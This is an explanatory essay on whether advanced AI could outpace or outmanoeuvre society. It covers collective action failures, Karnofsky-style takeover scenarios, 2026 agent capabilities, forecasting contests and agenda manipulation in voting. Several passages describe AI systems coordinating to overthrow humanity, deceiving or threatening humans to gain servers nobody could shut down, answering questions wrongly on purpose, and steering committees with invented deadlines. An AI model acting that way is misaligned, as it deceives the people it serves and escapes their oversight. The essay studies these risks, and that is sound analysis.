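# Can advanced AI outpace or outmanoeuvre human society and its institutions?

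## What would it mean for AI to outpace or outmanoeuvre society?

People control artificial intelligence (AI) collectively. Companies decide which systems to build and sell, legislatures and regulators set limits, courts settle who pays for damage, and customers can switch to other products. Humanity also has far more resources than AI. About eight billion people own the computers it runs on, write the laws and command the armies, and somebody can switch an AI system off. Some researchers argue that AI could nevertheless gain an advantage because people never all act as one. How much of their power they can use at any moment depends on how well they pool what they know, reach agreements and keep them, and they often do this badly.

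*Collective intelligence* is a group's ability to solve problems and make decisions, as distinct from the ability of its individual members. No employee of an aircraft maker could design and build an airliner alone, yet the firm does it routinely, and AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence. A group can also do worse than its members, as when a committee settles on a plan that each member privately thinks is foolish. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people decide and act together, such as a legislature, court, market or firm. When a small-claims judge retires, for example, tenants can still bring cases to the court under the same rules.

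In a *collective action problem*, each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off when everyone does it. Suppose ten households share a private lane full of potholes, and every £100 of repairs is worth £30 to each household. If all ten pay £100, each gets £300 of benefit and comes out £200 ahead. But whatever its neighbours do, a household that doesn't pay keeps £100 and loses only £30 of benefit, so it is £70 better off. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and each misses out on the £200. A *coordination problem* is milder: the parties would all gain from acting alike, but each needs assurance that the others will. For example, thirty friends may all want to move to a better messaging app, but none wants to be there alone. A believable announcement that everyone is moving on Sunday would solve their problem. A similar announcement wouldn't get the lane repaired,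 because each household would still be better off not paying, even if it trusted its neighbours to pay.

### Three ways of losing

AI outpaces a society when it changes faster than institutions can notice, decide and respond. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI having a strategy. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) roughly estimates that, with AI, a policy change that might take an organisation months can take days, while new skills, laws and social norms take weeks, months or years. Evidence of outpacing would come from comparing when a capability appeared, when the responsible body noticed it, and when that body took action that worked. In a small example from December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard when two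 OpenAI models solved its hardest cyberattack test, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This shows a delay in noticing, but not whether the response will also come too late.

To outmanoeuvre a group is to get one's way against it by exploiting how it makes decisions or how it is divided. A committee chair does this when she puts options to a vote in an order that favours the one she prefers. An AI system would need considerable skill to do the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list the abilities that matter for escaping human control, including planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and inferring what other people believe and want. Evidence that AI can outmanoeuvre a group would have to come from experiments or incidents in which an AI system got a group to do something that most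 of its members opposed. Figures on the pace of AI progress would be little evidence of this.

People could also lose influence gradually as AI takes over work and decisions in the economy, culture and the state because it is cheaper or better at them, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. This could happen even if the systems were competent and perfectly obedient. Evidence of it would come from long-term records of who earns, who decides, and whether people can still take back what they have handed over. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer exercise control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not mean losing control, since people may keep the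 right to decide and the means to replace the system.

### The argument and its disputed steps

The general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human control of AI depends on collective action.
2. Collective action fails in known ways.
3. Advanced AI can exploit those failures or make them worse.
4. AI systems suffer from them less than people do.
5. So AI could gain an advantage over human society without being stronger than humanity combined.

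Few people dispute that control of AI depends on collective action, but that dependence begins only when many companies and countries hold similar systems, or when hospitals and banks have come to rely on one. Before then, a company can shut down its own model without asking anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards.

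Participants in this debate also agree that collective action fails in known ways, and that some of the failures have been very large. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that nobody chose but competitive pressure brought about. But these failures don't mean that collective action always fails. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) starts from Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's preferences into a single social preference can be fair, consistent and free of a dictator. It then observes that human welfare has risen anyway, because technology and institutions let societies function despite their members' continuing disagreements.

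The same work gives a reason to think that AI makes the failures worse. Bad governance and contradictory goals used to play out over decades or centuries, often in one place, but AI speeds up decisions and ties distant parts of society more closely together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a more concrete mechanism. Many institutions rely on large-scale action taking time, money or labour, and AI can reduce these requirements enough to overwhelm the institutions. A planning office that reads every objection can cope when each one takes an evening to write, but may not when AI writes them. The net effect is disputed, because the planning office can use AI too. Sienicki and Sienicki add that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators for their hazards. They take this record as proof that institutions can improve,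 but not that they will improve enough or in time.

The most contested premise is that AI systems suffer less from these failures than people do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) support it in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that lists advantages software has over brains. An operator can copy an AI system exactly, memory included, and the copies can share what they learn much faster than people can by talking. Identical copies might also have less to bargain over than ten households on a lane. However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that good behaviour in single models does not carry over to groups of them, so developers must establish it again at each level of organisation. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, reached a related result in simulated communities by varying the models' ability and the group's rules separately.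 More capable agents did not necessarily form a more capable collective. Better rules helped where they fixed how the group built up shared information, but stopped helping where the signals were uninformative or impossible to check. If that holds generally, AI collectives, like human ones, need good institutions and can have bad ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has investigated how agents collaborated in a real case, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

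Even if all four premises are true, they show only that AI *could* gain an advantage. The better-coordinated side may still lose to one a thousand times its size. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* excerpts a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis of the book that did most to start this debate. Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish intelligence from resources, authority and coordination. The premises also don't establish that AI systems would try to gain an advantage. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. They report that experts disagree widely, with some finding such scenarios implausible and others considering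 outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book Davis was reviewing, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intelligence far above the human level might take. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide for the same reading group, summarises all three. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually produce the other two.

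Outpacing society requires speed, and quality would help most with outmanoeuvring it. The collective form invites comparison with society, which is itself a large number of intellects working together. Bostrom counted human networks and organisations among the possible routes to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, they grow more capable through better communication channels, better-aligned incentives and fewer bureaucratic failures. Bostrom also anticipated the premise that AI coordinates more easily, since copied digital minds could have well-aligned goals. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates how slowly organisations think. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company did its thinking earlier, perhaps over months or years, when it set up the procedures.

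*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues bluntly that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky recaps Bostrom's case about vastly superhuman AI, then makes one that assumes roughly human abilities. This second case relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Using a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, not counting any copies added later by earning money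 to rent more machines.

In reply to objections, he argues that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies, operate machines remotely and make money in financial markets. He adds that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not create a balance of power if the systems shared goals that differ from people's and worked together. There might be warning signs, but people in civil wars and revolutions go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to succeed together.

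Karnofsky's arithmetic covers only how many AI systems there could be. Much of his conclusion depends on the systems choosing to "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", which he asks readers to suppose from the start, leaving the reasons for later essays. He suggests in a footnote that they could coordinate by opening email accounts. Email would let them communicate, but the contested premise is again that hundreds of millions of copies, working for rival owners on different tasks, would want the same thing and trust one another. Karnofsky assumes that they would.

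His conclusion, that AI comes to rival humanity in population and resources, is also stronger than the argument needs. Genewein and colleagues set a similarly high bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. People often coordinate less well than that, and a system far below this bar might still outmanoeuvre a poorly coordinated society.

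### What AI agents can do in December 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools to pursue a task, with little human direction. The best agents can now do about a week of a skilled person's work where a computer can check the result, but they do much less well where success is a matter of judgement. METR grades tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. In January, the leading model succeeded about half the time at software tasks of about five hours, and Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November, when METR published its latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth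 of Human Work*, 2026). The trend is more certain than the individual task lengths. When ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). In computer security, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network into which the designers had planted no way of breaking in. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 of its runs, though AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public version carries (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Models did worse at a task that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs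 useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Getting one's way in a legislature or a boardroom probably resembles that kind of task more than it resembles breaking into a network, so these results support the fear of being outpaced more than the fear of being outmanoeuvred.

### AI acting on its own account, and people using AI

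Whether AI could outpace or outmanoeuvre *society* is mainly a question about AI systems that pursue ends nobody gave them, and about gradual displacement in which no one, human or machine, sets out to take anything. Misuse is a different problem. When a government uses AI to manipulate its opponents, or a gang uses it to rob a bank, the system works exactly as its user intends, and some people gain power over others while human beings as a whole still hold it. Bengio and colleagues class scams, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. The two categories can overlap. Someone might deliberately direct an AI system to escape control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI. The AI systems in Karnofsky's essay might also recruit human allies, using deception, threats or genuine promises, to rent servers and property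 for them, as one way of getting a base that nobody could shut down.

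## Is humanity taken together already smarter than an AI could be?

Karnofsky compares hundreds of millions of AI copies with the world's workforce, which measures humanity by its number of workers. Several writers think a headcount misses most of humanity's strength. They regard civilisation, with its markets, sciences and governments, as an existing superintelligence. In their view, a new AI would have to compete with all of it, which is much harder than outdoing any one person.

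### Civilisation as a superintelligence

The economist Robin Hanson defended a view of this kind in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI later collected their blog posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's ability). Yudkowsky thought that an AI in a single laboratory might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson replied that ability consists mostly of many separate pieces of know-how, which people all over the economy discover, sell and copy. He argued that a project working alone would have to rediscover what others trade, and that if it joined in the trade, it would pass on much of what it had gained.

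François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which each AI designs a better one. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet writes that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation, and that our environment is now what limits it. He adds that civilisation has long been improving itself. On this view, a cleverer brain, natural or artificial, would be one better part in a very large system.

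In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers with the example of the board game Go. Human masters learn from a vast number of past games and from other masters, and the program AlphaGo also started by learning from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and played far better than any person after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and problem-solving in general, since civilisation had no outside teacher either. But Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of practice games. Nobody can practise running a country that way, so the example is better evidence of what AI could do in mathematics than in politics.

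In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace illustrates the argument by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in present-day America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries, and from banks, the internet and other ways of working with strangers. Grace also points to the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. The arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not shorten the work to an afternoon, and she argues that adding an AI somewhat cleverer than him shouldn't either. Such an AI would also face people with the best AI tools of the day.

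The argument that humanity is collectively smarter counts most strongly against a single AI, or a few. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be enough to staff three thousand Manhattan Projects, if they worked together. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. They might still lack what people learn only by living and working with others, as well as the legal rights and jobs that let people turn ability into influence. If an AI's owners keep what it earns, its work does not make it richer. Greater intelligence also helps little with some tasks. Weather is chaotic, so even a superhuman forecaster probably couldn't predict it much further ahead than people do. Intelligence can help more in contests, such as outmanoeuvring a group, where an AI only has to be better than its opponent.

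Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, which leaves each party better off by its own standards. It proposes admitting AI systems as new participants and letting them check one another, as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. A participant that is small compared with the rest has reason to uphold the rules because it needs the others' work. That reason weakens as the participant grows, so the proposal works only if no AI or alliance of AIs becomes large enough to do without everyone else.

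The economist Glen Weyl also holds that "we are the superintelligence", but thinks it can decay. In a lecture in December 2025, summarised by Columbia University, he said that collective intelligence depends on what people understand others to believe. The strongest form of this shared understanding is *common knowledge*, which everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The thirty friends who want to change messaging apps need common knowledge, which a private message to each of them would not create. Weyl's example of an attack on common knowledge is China's "50 Cent Army", whose members flood social platforms with distracting and divisive posts. Such an attack can make a population lose the ability to act together even though none of its members has become less intelligent or less well informed.

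### Mistakes that outsiders can see

Yudkowsky's reply to people who call corporations superintelligent relies on two kinds of efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines. An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can never think of a better way to reach its goals than the one it chooses. It is *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to most people, so when it makes a move that looks like a blunder, they should conclude that they have missed something. The stock market is roughly epistemically efficient relative to most people, since hardly anyone can reliably predict that a large company's share price will move by 10 per cent within a month.

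Corporations fail the first test. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known for years that the company was making a mistake. The mistake persisted because they couldn't profit by correcting it. Yudkowsky adds that no market chooses strategies as well as share markets set prices. For example, nobody can spend a hundred million dollars on trading and get a nuclear plant design that no engineer could improve.

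Civilisation has trouble passing the same test, because its members can see many of its mistakes and often agree about them. All ten households on the potholed lane know that it needs repair, but they would be no more willing to pay for it if they were cleverer.

There are two good answers to Yudkowsky. The first, made in a reply below AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, is that efficiency is relative. A firm may be inefficient relative to a market and still outthink any person who tries to control it, so the history of controlling firms may hold lessons for AI. The second, from a commenter on the Arbital page, is that nothing much changes when a system becomes smarter in *every* way, because systems that are smarter in some ways can already be valuable or dangerous. Yudkowsky partly agreed, conceding that efficiency is often a stronger assumption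 than an argument needs. Both answers also make civilisation's overall superiority less reassuring, since an AI facing a legislature would only have to be better than that legislature at the specific task.

### Why groups can beat their members

Groups can divide up work, as the aircraft maker's staff do, and they also catch errors. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved logic and word problems much more often than individuals did. On the two hardest problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. Groups can also average their members' estimates. In a 1924 study of guesses at an object's weight, the average of a group's guesses was more accurate than individual guesses, and larger groups did better, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out.

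The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how strong this effect can be when people vote. Suppose voters choose between two options, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. With three voters, all are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 11 voters, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101, about 98 per cent. This result, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

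Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of *n* equally good estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 101 people and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to 101 ÷ 11, or about nine. Adding people hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is ten, even with a million estimators. The formula is for averages, but it gives a rough idea of what happens to votes. A majority of nine independent voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, is right about 73 per cent of the time, a long way below 98.

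Suppose the 101 voters can all ask the same AI model, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If they all follow its advice, each voter's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 80 per cent, because the voters are now all wrong at the same time. Most of that fall occurs even if only 30 voters follow the model and the other 71 still judge independently. The majority is then right about 81 per cent of the time, because when the model is wrong, at least 51 of the 71 independent voters have to be right to outvote its followers, and that happens only about 3 per cent of the time.

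The example assumes that the voters would be independent without the model, but real voters are less independent than that. A model that was right 99 per cent of the time would still be worth following, and people who used it to look up facts and then thought for themselves would lose less of the benefit of independent judgement. But an AI with its own aims could choose which questions to answer wrongly.

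### Experiments on groups

Researchers dispute whether some groups are generally smarter than others, as some people are. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into groups of two to five and set them visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for over 40 per cent of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or that of the cleverest member, and more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the talking.

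Bates and Gupta (2017) got a very different result in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, members' own IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and taking turns did not help. Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data in the same year and doubted that a general factor existed. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They found the factor again, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger body of data favours Woolley's side, though it comes partly from the same researchers. Small groups spending a few hours on puzzles are also very different from a parliament.

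Hong and Page (2004) suggested that variety can matter more than talent. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they simulated searchers looking for the highest of 2,000 random values, between 0 and 100, arranged in a circle. Each searcher could look ahead by three fixed distances. When none led to a higher value, the searcher stopped and a teammate with different distances took over. Ten searchers picked at random reached 94.5 on average. The ten with the best individual records did worse, averaging 92.6, because they used similar distances and got stuck in the same places.

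The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem published with these simulations is close to trivial. The theorem assumes that for every wrong answer, some searcher can find an improvement, then compares a group varied enough to include such a searcher with what amount to copies of the single best one. Her criticism is fair if the theorem is meant to be about hiring people. But an AI company can produce copies of its single best problem solver, and they might get stuck in the same places unless somebody deliberately makes them approach the problem differently.

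In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. Young experts recommended moves, including fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, whose analysis was especially influential. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into a game. In 2025 some 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in a version of chess with shuffled starting positions, which make memorised openings little use. Both crowds played far better than their typical member would have. But a chess program on an ordinary phone would beat Carlsen, and presumably also a crowd that only drew with him. So when AI is far enough ahead, even a hundred thousand people working together don't make up the difference.

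### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting is the closest thing to a regular contest between AI and organised human judgement. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in the tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others began running in the 2010s. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test using only questions whose answers nobody yet knew, so models could not have memorised them. On 200 of these questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model of the time.

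By July 2026 that lead had gone, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as of the autumn as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people, and a little over 61 for general-purpose language models without special preparation. Answering "50–50" to everything scores 50 and a perfect oracle scores 100, so the best humans and the best machines are both closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

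The human score, however, comes from questions that superforecasters answered in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would have done on today's. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, argues in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise do better. If so, ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters who made little use of their collective intelligence.

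The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the first problem by using new questions and a new human team each time. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI systems, using a score where zero means the two teams did equally well. Metaculus reports that the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 but only −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer round, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places when everyone competed individually.

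The summer round also tested whether a larger crowd of AI systems forecasts better. All 274 systems combined scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Metaculus had found the same pattern in spring and linked it to the lower skill of the added systems. Shared errors may also have contributed, since Metaculus itself ran about 60 of the 173 systems in the spring contest, all with the same instructions.

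AI has had more trouble beating a market. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the current market price or crowd estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 human and AI forecasters tested by 11 August. None reliably beat the price they had been shown, and 442 did worse. By Yudkowsky's definition, the market looked close to epistemically efficient relative to every AI system that had taken the test. It was not perfectly efficient, however. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices by itself, but the two combined were more accurate than the prices alone. Society can absorb an AI's knowledge in this way by letting it trade, although the price then depends less and less on human judgement.

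### What forecasting contests leave out

A government mostly wants to know what will happen *if* it adopts a policy, but forecasting contests rarely include such conditional questions. In November 2026, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI had done significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. If voters throw out a government because the economy is failing, its successor will probably preside over a bad economy that it didn't create. Since nobody can rerun history, the institute is testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where it can reload a saved position and change one thing.

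Human and AI forecasters also do badly at predicting progress in AI, the subject that matters most to whether AI could outpace institutions. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. An institution that had planned around those forecasts would have been unprepared.

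A good forecast also doesn't settle what to do. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers find a bare probability hard to use, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. He expects AI to explain this well, and much faster than a panel of people could. Harford worries about losing the panel. Planning exercises bring experts and decision makers together to think through possible futures, and Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A ministry that used AI for its forecasts instead might get better forecasts but lose these benefits.

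Contestants also don't have to persuade anyone, agree on what they want or keep a coalition together, and their forecasts seldom affect the events. Running a society and outmanoeuvring one both involve all these difficulties, but accurate prediction is more directly useful for outmanoeuvring. Someone who can predict how each committee member will vote on every pair of options can work out which order of votes will produce the result they want.

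## How can voting and committees be steered to results their members dislike?

Suppose a committee of three must choose one of three projects. Ann ranks them A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cath ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cath prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cath prefer C to A, so every project loses to one of the others by two votes to one. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*.

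The *agenda setter* is whoever chooses which options a group votes on and in what order. If the committee's chair puts A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If she starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The project she keeps until last always wins, so she can choose the result without persuading anyone or breaking a rule.

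Members can upset the chair's plan by thinking ahead. When A faces B first, Ann can see that if A wins, it will then lose to C, which she likes least. She votes for B instead, and B goes on to beat C. But each of the three orders still produces a different winner, so a chair who expects members to think ahead can still get the result they want by picking another order.

### What the theorems prove

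Voting methods other than majority rule can also produce cycles. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required the method to work whatever rankings people hold, and never to produce a cycle. He also required that the group rank one option above another if every member does, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how members rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which the group's ranking always follows one particular member's, meets all these conditions.

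Methods that avoid cycles usually break the last condition, and an agenda setter can exploit that too. Suppose five members each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points to A's six. Without C on the ballot, A would have won by three votes to two. A chair who wants B to win can therefore nominate C, even though no member ranks C first.

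Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem in the 1970s. It covers any voting rule that picks one winner without using chance, lets at least three options win and lets voters rank the options in any order. Unless the rule makes one voter a dictator, in some situations a voter will do better by voting against their real preferences, as Ann did. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise, or whether the voter would recognise one.

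Groups also have to agree on reasons, which creates a further problem that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the *discursive dilemma*. Imagine a hospital board that will buy an AI diagnosis system only if it is both safe and affordable:

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cath | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

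If the chair asks for a vote on the purchase, the board rejects it. If she asks about safety and cost separately and treats the purchase as following from the answers, the board buys the system. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when propositions are logically connected in this way, no procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements. Someone has to decide which questions determine the group's answer, and whoever summarises the discussion can do this without anyone noticing.

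### From nothing to 97 units in three votes

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how much an agenda setter might gain from cycles. According to McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models*, she can often reach any outcome she wants through a suitable series of majority votes. Here is an example in which three voters share 100 units and the setter, who has no vote, starts with none:

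| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 34 | 34 | 0 | 32 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 35 | 0 | 1 | 64 | 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | 2 and 3 |

An agenda setter can leave three voters much worse off through a series of proposals that each win a majority. Each proposal gives two voters one more unit, and the setter takes the rest from the third. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey proved that a chain of majority votes connects almost any two policies when the choice has several dimensions, preferences are continuous and no two people's preferences coincide locally. The chain can lead to policies that everyone likes less than some alternative.

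This example assumes that voters compare each proposal only with the current division and ignore what comes next. Suppose instead that they know all three proposals in advance. Voters 1 and 2 still accept the first, which gives them 34 each. But both reject the second, because they see that the third would then pass and leave them with almost nothing. The setter gets 32. She could do better by offering the 64-unit division first and the 32-unit one second. Voters 1 and 3 would accept the first offer because the alternative is slightly worse for both. But no list fixed in advance would get her 97 from voters who think ahead.

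*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a setter is harder to stop when she can adapt her proposals as she goes. Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly three rounds and that the setter will make whatever offer suits her best in each. If the voters reject her first proposal, she still has enough rounds left to reach the division that gives her 64, voter 2 nothing and voter 3 one unit. If they accept it, she will reach 97, but voter 2 will get one unit and voter 3 will get two. Voters 2 and 3 therefore support her in all three rounds, knowing the final outcome. The setter has created a collective action problem. All three voters would be better off if they refused everything, but they can't rely on one another to do so, since voters 1 and 2 would each accept an offer of 34 in the last round.

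Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point if, whatever other policy is in place, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in the standard model of policies with three or more dimensions, and in any decision about dividing benefits. Adding money for members' districts to a bill makes the condition hold for any decision. When the group is dividing benefits, requiring a larger majority does little to stop her. Three rounds are enough if the required majority is two-thirds or less, and four are enough if it is three-quarters.

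Other rules protect voters. If the setter may make only one proposal, she gets 32, and if every voter has a veto, she gets nothing. An open-ended process also restrains her, because voters know that she can amend a tempting offer after they accept it. Ali and colleagues find that she does no better without a deadline than with a single proposal, so she has a reason to invent a deadline. An AI system that kept telling a board it had to decide by Friday might be giving good advice, but the board should check who set the deadline.

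### Why real votes seldom spin out of control

Legislatures mostly don't change course constantly, as they would if majorities were easy to lead from one option to the next and back again. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined the best-known historical examples of such cycles and argued that nearly all of them were misreadings. If three people rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, and real people's rankings usually have more in common than random ones.

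Many choices lie along a line. Suppose three councillors' favourite school budgets are £10 million, £20 million and £30 million, and each prefers amounts closer to their favourite. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative, so £20 million wins whatever order the council votes in. Yet a chair who decides what reaches the ballot has power. Suppose the schools get nothing unless a budget passes, and she allows a vote only on £39 million. The middle councillor will accept it, because £39 million is closer to £20 million than zero is. Letting any member propose an amendment would remove that power.

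Legislative rules also create stability. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, examined voting on one dimension of a policy at a time. If a council settles the school budget first and the site of the new school afterwards, each choice lies along a line, and the chair can't trade one against the other. According to *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, even without such rules it is much easier to lead a series of votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it.

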